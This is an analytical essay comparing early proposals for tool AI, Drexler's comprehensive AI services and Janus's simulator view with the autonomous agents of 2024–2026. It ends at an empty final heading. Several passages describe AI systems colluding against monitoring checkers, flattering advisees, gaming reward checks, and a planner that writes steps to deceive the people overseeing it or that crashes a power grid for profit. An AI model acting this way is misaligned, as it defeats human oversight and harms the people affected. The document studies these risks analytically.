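# Tool AI, AI services and simulators: early expectations compared with the autonomous agents of 2024 to 2026

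## What separates a tool, a service, a simulator and an agent

Tool AI, AI services and simulators are three accounts of how artificial intelligence could become very capable without becoming an agent with goals of its own. A tool AI works out answers or options, displays them and leaves every action to a human. In the services account, general intelligence is a large and growing collection of AI systems that each do a limited job. In the simulator account, a language model, which is a program that continues text, can produce a character who has goals without having those goals itself. Writers proposed these ideas between 2012 and 2022, largely in response to others who expected advanced AI to be a single machine that pursues an objective and is powerful enough to reshape the world. Critics replied that competition would turn the tools into agents. Since 2024, AI companies have sold systems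 that operate computers and work for hours with little supervision, so the early expectations can now be checked against working products.

The argument goes back to May 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, an executive at the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed AI risk with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI (GiveWell, 2011). A year later, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) made the case for tools, and two of the institute's staff had replied by September. The essayist Gwern made the opposing case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay still being revised after the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed services as a model of general intelligence. It collected drafts he had circulated since December 2016, some of them answers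 to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, a writer called Janus argued in *Simulators* that language models fitted none of the existing categories. Scott Alexander discussed this claim on his blog Astral Codex Ten the following January. In 2024 Anthropic enabled its Claude 3.5 model to view screenshots, move a cursor and click, and OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treated systems built on such models as a new class of agent. In April 2026 *Long-running Agents*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), described agents that keep making progress for hours, days or weeks and resume where they left off.

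### One trip, four forms

Suppose someone wants four days in Lisbon in May for under £900.

A tool AI displays a few itineraries, with prices and the reasons for the ranking. The traveller books one, or changes the dates and asks again. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best. In his account, both tools and agents calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a body of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a human, while the agent executes A. In the travel example, A is a set of bookings, P is how well they suit the traveller, and D is the current fares and room rates.

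With AI services, one system searches fares, another checks entry rules, another takes the payment, and a coordinating system passes the results between them. The forum LessWrong defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. Unlike tools in Karnofsky's sense, services may act, as the payment system does when it moves money. Drexler contrasted services with the "AGI agent" (artificial general intelligence), by which he meant a single, general, self-modifying system that pursues goals of its own. His model did include ordinary task-doing agents, as one kind of product that the collection of services could supply. He called the whole collection, including the service of developing new services, comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

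If a language model receives the opening lines of a conversation between a travel agent and a customer who wants to see Lisbon, it will continue the conversation. The travel agent asks about dates, recommends a hotel near the river and says the seats are reserved, although the model has only produced text and no seats have been booked. The model is the simulator, and the travel agent is a simulacrum, a character or process that appears in the text. The travel agent is trying to make a sale, but the model would just as readily continue the lines of the customer or of a rival agent trying to steal the business. Janus's argument starts from this mismatch between the model and its characters.

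An autonomous agent, as the term is used here, is any AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a result without human approval of each step. Asked to arrange a trip, it opens the airline's site, compares flights, fills in the forms and pays. If the first hotel is full, it books another, and the traveller gets a confirmation. Part of Gwern's case is that this appeals to people, who want to reach their destination rather than get good advice about the route.

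### From predicted text to a booked flight

Most of today's agents are built on a simulator. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The model is a network of simple units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. For each piece of text, the training procedure computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has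 learned a good deal about geography, transport and food, because that knowledge helps it predict what people write about them. The penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the text, so a story in which the travel agent loses the tickets is as good a target as one in which the holiday goes well.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that behaviour with a high score, or reward, becomes more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two sources for the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects what people prefer, so a courteous and accurate travel agent would score higher than a rude one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check on correctness, which suits mathematics and computer code. A developer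 could build a similar check for travel by setting up a mock booking site, letting the model use it, and testing whether a reservation exists for the right dates at under £900. The model would be rewarded for any sequence of clicks that passes the check, including sequences no human would have thought of or wanted. Drexler pointed out, however, that after training a system exercises its skills without receiving any reward.

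The language model at the centre of an agent mostly outputs text, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into actions. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* describes the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and maintains state. The older word "scaffolding" means much the same. For the Lisbon trip, it works roughly like this. The harness gives the model the traveller's request, a list of the available tools and the format for calling them. The model outputs a line in that format, such as a flight search with two airports and a date. The harness detects the line, runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model continues from the longer text, perhaps with a request to open a hotel's page, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs a closing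 message or the harness reaches a limit on time or money. Payment works the same way, except that the harness may hold the request until the traveller clicks a button.

*Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) defines a coding agent as the model plus everything people build around it. Without the payment tool in its harness, the Lisbon agent becomes something close to a tool AI, with the same weights and training. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the general point that one model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and tools. Karnofsky's choice between displaying an action and executing it therefore still exists, as a setting in the harness. The two are not fully separate, because a model that searches forty web pages to compile a list has already taken forty actions. Karnofsky anticipated some of this and allowed his tool a predetermined, safe set of simple actions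 for collecting data.

### Five properties that travel under one name

The word "agent" has never had a settled meaning in computer science. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions. The 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. Two years later, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required an autonomous agent to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", which would exclude most software then and perhaps now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a definition between these two: systems that autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals. Some researchers want the term redefined, as the title of *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) makes clear.

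The looseness matters here because the people in the debate were often worried about different things. Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten separates an agent, which pursues a goal such as stopping global warming without further human intervention, from a "genie", which carries out an order and then awaits the next one. The Lisbon booking system is a genie by that standard, although any company selling it today would call it an agent. At least five properties hide under the word:

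1. Acting without approval of each step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from zero, where a system can act only as a human dictates, to five, where it needs no oversight at all. A booking agent that does everything itself but asks before it pays would be around three.
2. Working for a long time. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%.
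3. Being one general system and not many specialised ones. The model that books the flight may also write software and explain tax law, or it may be a fare-searcher with a narrow job in a larger arrangement.
4. Having goals that outlast the task. A bounded task has a limited scope, budget and duration, and once the hotel has confirmed there is nothing left to pursue. Much of the classic fear about AI concerns instrumental goals, things such as money or staying switched on that help with many other goals. A system that is finished on Tuesday has little use for them on Wednesday.
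5. Starting work unprompted. This would be an agent that notices an empty week in the calendar and books Lisbon without a request from anyone.

Even ordinary machines can have some of these properties without the others. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that starts itself from time to time to check the dust on the floor. It does this without anyone's approval, but it can do almost nothing else. A driverless taxi makes split-second decisions with no human in the loop, but the passenger chooses the destination. Chai and Railton think most current AI agents are like the taxi in that humans set the end goal and the system chooses the sub-goals and the plan. A plain chatbot is far more general than either machine but takes no action beyond its replies.

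Several researchers have concluded that a single scale of agency is inadequate. *Active Inference* (2026) objects to the common "levels of autonomy" because they imply one spectrum where there are several. Chai and Railton instead place each system as a point in a space of seven capacities, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can change and how much that matters), goal complexity and generality. The five properties above differ from both sets because they follow the points on which writers from 2012 to 2022 disagreed. The later sections score each property separately, because "AI became agentic" could easily be true of the first and false of the fourth.

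### How to score an old expectation

Claims about what AI could be, what it will be and what it should be often appear in the same paragraph. Within a page, Karnofsky held that a tool-AGI is possible, that it "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", and that it would be far safer than an agent. Only the "default picture" claim is a forecast. A market full of AI agents that make bookings would count against it, but would not affect the claims about possibility and safety. Drexler was open about mixing forecast and recommendation, and stated in a section title that the services model has "both descriptive and prescriptive aspects". His case is slightly harder to score because he also thought developers would find the prescription natural and practical to follow. If they have ignored it, that is some evidence against him as a forecaster.

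A forecast also earns little credit for coming true if the other side expected the same thing. Karnofsky gets little credit for the chatbots of 2022 looking a lot like tools, because Gwern had already described tool AI as "just an extrapolation of current systems" and was making a claim about what would come next. The existence of autonomous agents gets no score, because every side expected somebody to build them. Drexler wrote that "people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world." Karnofsky discussed the argument that rival teams would race to build agents, and he answered that this called for security measures, not that it would never happen.

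Gwern's argument implies that the traveller's "approve" button should tend to disappear, because the human becomes the slowest part of the process. But he gave no date, and he allowed that regulation and fear of disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", so a button that survives in 2026 is only weak evidence against him. Drexler's model also allows the button to disappear, provided that the job stays bounded. An agent that books the flight and stops is consistent with his model, but one that kept back part of the holiday budget to pay for its own servers would be strong evidence against it.

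## The case for tools and bounded services

Karnofsky came to the subject as a charity evaluator at GiveWell. People kept asking GiveWell whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations, and his 2012 essay explained why he didn't recommend it. The institute's staff expected that someone would eventually build an AGI, which they pictured as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. They thought it would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and that it would reshape the world to maximize that score. The institute therefore wanted a theory of "Friendliness" that programmers could use to choose a safe utility function.

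Karnofsky put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90% even if the institute built the machine, wrote a formal argument that its goals were safe, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument carefully. He quoted the computer engineer Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find a mistake in the proof, or find that they had formalised the wrong notion of security. Cryptographers have had decades of practice, whereas the builders of an all-powerful machine would have only one attempt and no chance to learn from their mistakes.

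### Show the plan or carry it out

Karnofsky proposed using tools to get the practice. A driver who dislikes the route that Google Maps suggests can change the settings or ignore the advice, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. He thought nearly all software could work this way, including software that people had seen act on its own. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could instead have had it list its top candidate answers with a score for each.

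Karnofsky's safety argument is that a tool and an agent perform the same calculation in the first of his two steps, so if programmers can separate that step from the second, they can leave out the instructions to execute the result. He called it a category error to describe the resulting program as wanting anything, because neither of its steps tells it to maximise a quantity in the world. His tool therefore differs from the "oracle" that the institute's staff had discussed, an AI with goals of its own that humans lock in a box and question. An oracle might lie to get out, whereas a tool would have no motive to hide a mistake, though it might misread the question and put a terrible option at the top of the list.

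He had two reasons for making this the default picture of AGI. First, practically all existing software could run as a tool, and such software kept becoming better than people at new things. Second, he had an intuition that intelligence inherently involves considering several actions and scoring each before doing any of them, though he said he did not hold this with high confidence.

The record was good evidence about the software of 2012, but the intuition has held up less well. It fits a route planner, whose programmers wrote the scoring rule and can read it. Even then, it fitted some systems badly. A prize-winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and nobody could easily have explained why it gave a particular film four stars. A large neural network need not contain a separate list of scored actions that a programmer could print out. Developers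 can still choose whether the harness displays an action or executes it, but that choice does not give them the transparent view of the machine's reasoning that Karnofsky counted among the main benefits of a tool.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had made a different objection in an earlier essay. He argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide which facts to acquire, which lines of reasoning to follow, and how to improve its own code. Karnofsky found this vague and said it did not address the comparison with ordinary software. He had a point, since a chess program selects which moves to examine without having any desires. But Yudkowsky was describing a system that manages a long inquiry, which has to make many choices before it has any results to display.

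Others told Karnofsky that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own source code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He disputed both claims. He argued that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. He also expected that any software able to improve itself in the relevant way would already be useful as a powerful tool, which people could consult before self-improvement became dangerous.

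Karnofsky's answer about data collection conceded more than he seems to have noticed. He said that a tool that needed more information could recommend how to get it, and a human could approve the request. Once experience had shown that certain steps of human review were unnecessary, programmers could remove them, domain by domain. This is sensible engineering, but it also turns a tool into something that acts without approval, and Karnofsky did not say when programmers should stop.

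Elsewhere in the essay he suggested that specialised AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless by then. He compared some of the institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the internet. He raised the idea that specialised AI would transform the world first only as a possibility, but Drexler built a whole model of AI development around it.

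### Drexler's argument in four premises

Like Karnofsky, Drexler started from ordinary software, but he did not require a human to carry out every action. He focused on how people would organise AI development. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019) condenses his argument into six questions and answers for a workshop in Puerto Rico. It argues that AI systems come from research and development, that they perform tasks, and that they will in future automate the tasks humans now do. Research and development is itself "a bunch of tasks to automate", and automating it makes the technology improve recursively, which leads to comprehensive AI services. The full report adds two more steps, about the limits of practical tasks and the value of AGI agents.

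**Research automation drives progress.** If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate the tasks people still do in AI research. That would speed up progress without any machine having to rewrite itself. Drexler's examples included devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires universal competence. By 2017 researchers had used reinforcement learning to discover better networks and training algorithms, but people still had to define what the search should cover, and Drexler expected that kind of human insight to be needed for some time.

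The older picture, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, put this whole feedback loop inside one machine. Drexler thought building it that way would only make the job harder, because developers would face the same research problems as everyone else and then have to pack all the solutions into a single autonomous agent. He saw no benefit from the extra work.

**Services, including services that develop new services, can cover every task.** Drexler redefined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. For people, learning to program seems different in kind from programming a computer, because the learning happens inside a person's head. For software, the difference can disappear, because adding an ability means building a system that has it, and the builder need not change. If an engineering firm wants a system that designs footbridges and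 none exists, development services can interpret the request, suggest designs for the system, train it and test it. No single system needs to know both how to build AI and how to design a bridge.

The case for bounded services depends on separating learning from use. Drexler asked his readers to imagine a brilliant scientist who loses the ability to form long-term memories. We would still call the scientist intelligent, and in software that condition is normal, because each released version can stay fixed while its developers train the next one elsewhere. In Drexler's example of self-driving cars, a car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete with a fleet that shared its data. If N cars share what they record, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car also falls to 1/N. If developers promptly correct each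 new error, the chance that it will affect a particular car is at most 1/N.

This premise is weak because it can become true by definition. Drexler wrote that anyone who proposes a service beyond the reach of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or is rejecting it, for example as infeasible. If "comprehensive" covers everything, no achievement by an AGI agent could show that services do less. But the definition rests on a practical claim that can be wrong, namely that people can supply all these abilities through separate development and delivery without losing speed, quality or money.

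**Practical tasks have limits.** Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that a wide range of final goals would lead an intelligent agent to the same instrumental goals. Drexler recalled an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky: a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to convert everything within reach into chess-playing hardware. Drexler replied with another of Bostrom's theses, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. If so, a highly intelligent system can have a very limited goal. Google's translation system aims only to translate the sentence it is given, and a far more intelligent translator would have no more reason to acquire resources such as a power station.

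He went further and argued that stronger optimisation makes a system safer if its task is bounded. Abilities that do not help with the task use up resources, so a developer who optimises hard for the task will remove them, much as a racing car has no room for a busload of passengers. In his words, optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination." He said the argument holds only if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and the developer penalises resource use and side effects. If a system is rewarded for an unlimited result and not penalised for what it uses up, optimisation favours adding abilities instead of removing them.

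Drexler argued that essentially all practical tasks "are (or can be)" bounded. The words in brackets matter because they cover tasks that could be bounded but might not be. A request to translate a letter is already bounded, but a company that asks an AI to keep sales growing could either break the request into bounded pieces or leave it as it stands. For a hard case, Drexler took a worry raised by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replied that cancer research consists of thousands of jobs, from modelling cells to dividing up budgets, and involves doctors, regulators and ethics rules. He found it hard to imagine developers training one generic system on all of it as a single task.

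**AGI agents therefore add little.** People had given two reasons to expect them: self-improving AI would almost unavoidably become an AGI agent, or such an agent would be so valuable that nobody could resist building it. Drexler argued that research automation removes the first reason and general development services remove the second. Customers pay to have a car driven or a theorem proved, and neither requires a machine with its own plans.

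Drexler expected AI products to include agents that perform tasks. He denied only that progress needs AGI agents and that they offer anything compelling. In section 12 he wrote that AGI probably will be built "unless actively prevented", given how many people want to realise the dream of it. His account would be consistent with an AGI agent built for glory after services had covered most of the economy, but not with one built early because nothing else could do the work.

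### Claims that events could refute

The report's claim most open to challenge is in section 17, where Drexler thought that end-to-end reinforcement learning would not eventually produce one undivided system that does everything. In end-to-end training, the developer scores the final result and does not divide the work into parts. By 2019 researchers had used this method to train networks, from raw inputs and reward alone, to play video games and control simulated walking bodies. But training on one game had proved hard to transfer even to similar games. Drexler asked what inputs, outputs and objectives would suit a single system that had to hold conversations, drive a car and conduct AI research. He called it "implausible" that reinforcement learning on one system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving.

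Drexler argued that broad ability is best built by combining focused competencies. A system trained only on road traffic may rarely see a child run after a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so a driving system would do better to draw on a separately trained model of human behaviour. Critics answered at the time that end-to-end training usually beats systems that engineers have divided by hand, because the training finds better divisions than the engineers do. If one model, trained by reinforcement learning on many unrelated tasks, outperforms the specialists at a comparable cost, Drexler was wrong on this point. Finding that the product sold to customers has several components would not be enough to show that he was right.

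In Section 18, Drexler separated three things that many safety arguments conflated when they treated a system trained with rewards as an agent that seeks reward: the developers, who want a useful product; the training system, which runs trials and adjusts the network; and the trained agent, which plays the game or drives the car. The training system gives rewards rather than receiving them. The rewards also don't measure value consistently. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games, the scores were on different scales, so its researchers could not just add them up and had to keep adjusting them so that they remained useful as training signals.

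All of this correctly describes how the training works, but it leaves open whether a trained network comes to pursue its own score anyway. Answering that requires experiments on trained systems. Drexler did not present the distinction as a guarantee. He imagined a system driven by reinforcement learning, with full access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts, and he noted that it could profit by betting on a fall in share prices and then crashing a power grid.

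Using AI systems to check other AI systems works only if the checkers don't collude with the systems they check. In section 20, Drexler argued that such collusion is easy to disrupt. Collusion is easiest when the actors are few and similar, share a history and objectives, meet repeatedly, can see each other's moves, and can succeed without everyone taking part. Developers can avoid these conditions by having many different systems propose answers and many others criticise them, giving each system only the information its job needs, and resetting the systems between problems so that none remembers earlier dealings. One honest critic is then enough to expose a deceptive answer.

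The usual counterargument was that superintelligent systems, even in near-isolation, would deduce that others like them existed and work out a common plan. Drexler replied that such intelligent systems would also deduce that there were systems unlike them, including rivals and judges, and would see that the conspiracy would probably fail. He claims that collusion *can* be avoided, so a few colluding AIs would not refute him. His claim would be much harder to defend if systems with different training and opposed objectives kept colluding after developers had taken these precautions.

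Drexler came closest to a direct forecast about human control in Section 27. He accepted that competition would push people to let AI handle fast, "tactical" decisions, as in missile defence or financial trading, where a human would be too slow. He thought strategy was different because quality matters more than speed. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose among them. Strategies revised deliberately over years, such as US nuclear strategy, can still include instant responses. He therefore expected senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody removed them by force.

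This is Karnofsky's tool again, placed at the top of an organisation whose lower levels run by themselves. It brings back the worry about tricks, since an adviser can steer a client without executing anything. In section 25 Drexler offered a partial solution, which is to change how developers score advice. Suppose a plan is worth V if the client adopts it and nothing otherwise, and the client adopts it with probability p. An adviser scored on results has an expected score of p × V. If V is 10, honest advice that the client accepts half the time scores 5 on average, and flattery that raises p to 0.9 scores 9. If developers instead score the value of the plan *given that the client adopts it*, both kinds of advice score 10, so flattery no longer helps. But he conceded that companies compete for customers, who may well prefer the flatterer.

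The claim about strategy would be wrong if boards and governments routinely let AI set their objectives because those who insisted on setting their own were losing to those who did not. AI agents that write software or trade shares on someone's instructions are weak evidence for or against it. Drexler also expected people to keep a role in AI research without slowing it down. In section 24 he distinguished participation, where a human has to act before the work can continue, from guidance and monitoring, where humans set aims and watch from outside. Only participation causes delay, so a lab under pressure could give it up and keep the other two.

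### Would services come first?

In Section 29, Drexler makes the claim with the largest consequences for safety, that highly capable services "will (or readily could)" exist before AGI agents do. People would then be able to use those services for advice and defence when the agents arrive. In the older scenarios, humanity had nothing comparable to help it face a superintelligence. Drexler's claim is hard to score because only "will" is a forecast. If AGI agents came first, it might still be true that the services readily could have, and the world would have missed an opportunity.

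Readers of the report noticed the difficulty within months. In 2019 some of them tried to extract its boldest predictions for the next ten years, looking for events that Drexler would consider fairly likely and that people with the older picture of AGI would not. They found little. One reader suggested that Drexler might put the chance of research moving away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within a decade at 15%, while people with the older picture might say 25%. Both figures were guesses about other people's opinions, and a single outcome would be only weak evidence for one over the other.

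A more concrete proposal, also from a reader rather than Drexler, concerned jobs. It used a list of cognitively difficult occupations, such as lawyer, doctor, engineer, accountant and chief executive. An occupation would count as automatable if a publicly available AI service let an equally skilled person do the work as well in under 25% of the time a specialist used to need, or let someone with little training do it in about the specialist's time. The prediction was that over 75% of the listed occupations would be automatable within 75% of the time until a single superhuman AGI was developed.

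If AGI arrives 20 years after the prediction, most of the jobs must be automatable by year 15, which leaves five years to prepare. If AGI takes only two years, the jobs must be automatable within a year and a half, which leaves six months. Another reader objected that a lead so short would hardly matter. The defence was that a fixed number of years would turn the test into a bet on how soon AGI comes, which the services model does not address. Both were right, because the fraction tests the order of events, but safety depends on the length of the gap. The deadline is also a fraction of an unknown period, so nobody can finish scoring the test until AGI exists and everyone agrees that it does. The proposer admitted that the three percentages were arbitrary.

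The definition of "automatable" is also more compatible with AI services than it may appear. A job counts as automatable if a person with an AI can do it faster. A world where a lawyer supervises an AI and one where an AI runs the law firm would both meet this definition, but Drexler's readers mostly wanted to know which of the two to expect.

### Forecast, advice and admitted dangers

Drexler's report mixes forecast with recommendation. He wrote in section 4 that developers already build task-focused systems through a separate research process, that this approach can scale up to very advanced AI, and that it makes classic AGI risks easier to avoid. He therefore advised developers to stick to it deliberately. He thought it fortunate that the safer approach was also the existing one, because people adopt safety measures more readily when these fit the direction the industry is already taking.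 But his advice is easy to follow only if his description is accurate. If one large general agent is the quickest route to a good product, developers who follow his advice give up that advantage, and he offered no argument that companies would do so.

Drexler warned that services could themselves be dangerous. The first danger he listed in section 14 was that services able to build anything can build a dangerous AGI agent. Services can also help people who intend harm, and disrupt jobs and privacy even when nobody intends harm. Some would please the people they damage. His example was XiaoIce, a chatbot whose designers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships with its users and to keep them talking for as long as possible. XiaoIce is a bounded service by most of his criteria, so limiting a service's task does not ensure that the task is a good one.

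Two of his warnings concern the model's basic assumptions. Connected services might together start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and he saw no clear line that would let developers recognize when this had happened. People might also deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as "money-maximizers", which he said present particularly difficult problems. This example is hard to reconcile with his view that AGI agents offer no compelling value, because a machine that makes its owner richer without supervision has obvious value. His argument that practical tasks are bounded works best for people who want a particular thing done, and less well for those who just want more money, because that goal has no natural stopping point.

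### An agent assembled from services

Critics soon objected that if the services included a very good planner and something that carries out plans, a reckless programmer could connect the two, add internet access, and have an AGI agent almost as soon as the services were good enough. Responsible people would have no time in between to prepare their defences. Drexler had written that an AGI agent would need conceptual breakthroughs that services do not, but he mostly argued that AGI is no simpler than services. That is a reason to expect AGI no earlier than the services, but it does not explain why AGI would come much later once all the parts are available.

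Defenders of the model replied that the assembled system would still differ from the agent Drexler had in mind. For example, a planner might think for an hour and return a plan, and an executor might read the plan and perform the next step, both of which are bounded tasks. Together they can work through a project that lasts for months, though neither has an aim that lasts that long and nobody has trained the whole system to pursue one. The long-term aim is in the written plan, which a person or another AI can read and object to.

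But a plan can be dangerous even if the planner finished its work in an hour. A planner asked to cure cancer might write a plan that includes deceiving the people who would otherwise stop it, and the executor would follow that step like any other. The defenders conceded this, but still argued that a written plan is easier to inspect than a goal encoded in a network, so inspection could become normal practice. That seems right, but safety then depends on the inspection, and the definition of a service doesn't prevent a programmer who wants speed from removing the step that makes the plan readable.

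A subtler form of the worry doesn't depend on a reckless programmer. Owners of AI services would be tempted to give them broader and longer-lasting aims, because human attention would be their scarcest resource. The same thing happens in business as owners have more to oversee. The owner of one restaurant can tell the cooks exactly what to do. The owner of a chain with thousands of staff has to give managers broader aims, such as keeping customers happy at a reasonable cost, and let them work out the rest. An investor with shares in fifty companies gives hardly any instructions and rewards profit. At each stage, the person in charge has less time for each decision, so the aims become wider and last longer.

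The comparison with companies is also somewhat reassuring. Companies have broad aims and cause more harm than pure tools would, but most of them work within limits, and an owner can cap what they spend on expansion. Trading software suggests that a fast system doesn't need a broad aim. Its owners can do the learning and set the strategy beforehand, so the deployed program only has to react to the next price. One reader sympathetic to Drexler concluded that human-level services would arrive between a few months and ten years before AGI with broad goals, if the leading developers were at least moderately responsible. A gap of a few months would leave very little time for the preparations Drexler hoped for.

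### Language models and the open agency

Drexler finished his report just before large language models came to dominate the field. In section 21 he used translation to argue that a system can have very broad knowledge and still do a narrow job, and he expected translators to improve as they absorbed history, chemistry and everything else people write about. He did not foresee that the same network would also write chemistry essays and computer programs. In 2023 he acknowledged that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated, but he held that his abstract model of how people develop and organise AI still fitted quite well.

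That year he also recast the proposal as an "open agency", which he contrasted with a single agent that makes and carries out its own plans. In an open agency, some AI models propose different plans for a large project and others criticise them. People compare the plans and criticisms, then choose a plan. Systems with limited tasks carry it out in stages, while others check the results and report back. A city could use AI at every stage of a flood barrier project without any single system having the barrier as its goal.

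Most of this was already in the 2019 report, where Drexler's answer to collusion included rival proposers and critics, and his account of strategy had humans choose among options. Language models make the arrangement much easier to set up. A developer no longer has to train a planner and a critic separately, because one model can fill either role with different instructions. But a planner and a critic that are copies of one network share their training and probably their blind spots, and Drexler listed similarity between actors as one of the conditions that make collusion easier.

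## The case that language models are simulators, not agents

Unlike Drexler, who fitted language models into a theory he already had, Janus started from the models. By September 2022, Janus had spent a great deal of time generating text with GPT-3, sometimes hundreds of pages at a stretch, and had found that the vocabulary of AI safety didn't describe the results. People in the field discussed an AI's goals, its capacity to deceive and how it might escape confinement, but GPT-3 just continued text. In *Simulators*, Janus tried to work out what kind of thing GPT-3 was, starting with existing categories.

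### Four names that did not fit

Janus used "agent" to mean a system that takes open-ended actions to optimise for an objective. GPT-3 could produce characters who fit this definition, making plans and persuading each other. But the objective changed with the prompt, and the model would just as readily write the accident that ruined a character's plan. Gwern had remarked that people who use GPT for long enough come to think of it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus thought this was like calling physics an agent that cares only about obeying physical law. Thinking of GPT this way also leads to bad predictions, because an agent that valued accurate prediction would have reason to make its future text easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being switched off. Pretraining does not encourage any of this. It compares each guess with the next word of an existing document,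 so a guess cannot earn a better score by changing what comes later.

An oracle is meant to give true answers, whereas GPT-3 was trained to produce realistic text, including the mistakes people often make. One user got a correct answer from GPT-3 by telling it to simulate a supersmart version of itself. A wrong answer therefore shows only that one prompt failed. Janus complained that researchers were underestimating the model by testing it as if it were sitting an exam.

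A genie is an AI that carries out orders. The GPT-3 of early 2022 carried out many orders badly, because it simply continued them as text. Janus accepted that InstructGPT and Codex, OpenAI's models for following instructions and writing code, behaved like genies, but saw instruction-following as one of many patterns in human writing.

Janus's case against calling GPT-3 a tool is weaker. Janus defined a tool as a system, such as Google Maps, that is optimised for one specific task, and GPT-3 had no specific task. But Karnofsky had defined a tool as a system that displays a result rather than acting on it. GPT-3 in a text window, where a human decides what to do with the output, is a tool by his definition, and Janus agreed that it looked like one from outside. The argument therefore does little to undermine Karnofsky's proposal.

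Janus called language models "simulators". To test the term, Janus listed short definitions of older types of AI and had GPT-3 complete the list by defining a simulator. Under GPT-3's definition, a simulator optimises only for realism, though it might generate agents and oracles in the process.

### The detective and the murderer

Suppose a model receives the first half of a country-house mystery. The library clock stopped at ten past nine, but the maid heard it strike ten. The model continues the detective's reasoning and concludes that somebody turned the hands back, so the killer probably has a good alibi for ten past nine. The next chapter opens in the murderer's bedroom. With the same weights, the model now continues the murderer's thoughts, in which he decides to burn the gloves tonight and mention to the detective that the gardener owed the dead man money.

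The detective wants to expose the truth and the murderer wants to hide it, but training favours neither goal. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the words the author wrote. Suppose the detective notices the clock in 70% of novels that reach this point and misses it in the rest. If the model gives probability q to her noticing, its average penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. If the model had her notice the clock 99% of the time, its average penalty would be about 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model to have her miss the clock 30% of the time, which no agent trying to solve the murder would do.

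Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics and its characters to things that obey them. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so nobody takes the failure as a measure of what the laws can produce.

Janus's general claim, the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. This follows from Bostrom's thesis about intelligence and goals, which Drexler had used, if agents are among the things a model can predict. Janus rejected the idea that a model can be no more capable than the best writer it learned from, because the writers' combined work reveals more about the world than any one of them knew.

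Janus qualified the claim in the essay's opening summary, saying that GPT is a simulator insofar as it is "inner-aligned", meaning that training has produced a predictor and not a system with some other aim that happens to predict well. If GPT is not inner-aligned, the thesis may not hold. Janus left open how to test for inner alignment.

### What Janus did and did not forecast

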